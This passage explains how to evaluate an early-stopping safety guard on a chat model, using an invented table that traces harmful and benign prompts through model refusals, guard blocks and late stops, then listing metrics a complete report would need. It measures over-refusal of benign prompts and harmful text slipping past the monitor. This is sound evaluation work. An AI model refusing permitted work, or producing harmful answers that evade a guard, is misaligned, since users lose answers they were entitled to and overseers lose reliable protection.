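The confusion can also lead developers to fix the wrong component. Lenin and colleagues point out that when a guard reacts to an alarming prompt, its errors look like over-refusal in the totals. But retraining the chat model would not help, because the chat model answered properly.

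A full report on an early-stopping system would follow each prompt through both the model and the guard. With invented figures, its main table might look like this:

| What happened | 1,000 harmful prompts | 1,000 benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused and the user saw the refusal | 700 | 40 |
| The model refused, but the guard stopped the refusal | 20 | 5 |
| The user received a complete safe answer | 60 | 910 |
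| The guard stopped a safe answer | 30 | 45 |
| The guard stopped a harmful answer before the user saw any harm | 120 | 0 |
| The guard stopped a harmful answer too late | 50 | 0 |
| The user received a complete harmful answer | 20 | 0 |

On the benign prompts, the model's over-refusal rate is 4.5% and the guard's false positive rate is 5%. These add up to 9.5%, but only 9% of users went without a full answer, because five of the responses the guard wrongly blocked were already refusals. On the harmful prompts, the model wrote 190 harmful answers. The guard stopped 170 of them, a recall of 89%, but stopped only 120 (63%) before any harmful text reached the user. Harmful text therefore reached the user in 70 of the 1,000 cases.

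The study by Mishra and colleagues has no such end-to-end figures, and the ProbGuard test of stopping after ten tokens covers only the harmful column. To make such a table useful to an operator, a report would also need:

- the stopping threshold, chosen on separate data, and the same table at several other thresholds
- the number of harmful tokens shown before each late stop, and how much of each safe answer the user lost
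- results for benign prompts that resemble the harmful ones, and separately for a sample of ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are far rarer
- separate counts for partial answers, and for answers that warn or decline before helping
- the judge's agreement with at least two people on each kind of response, and the main results under a second judge
- the same figures for a guard that reads only the prompt, and for one that stops every response at the first check
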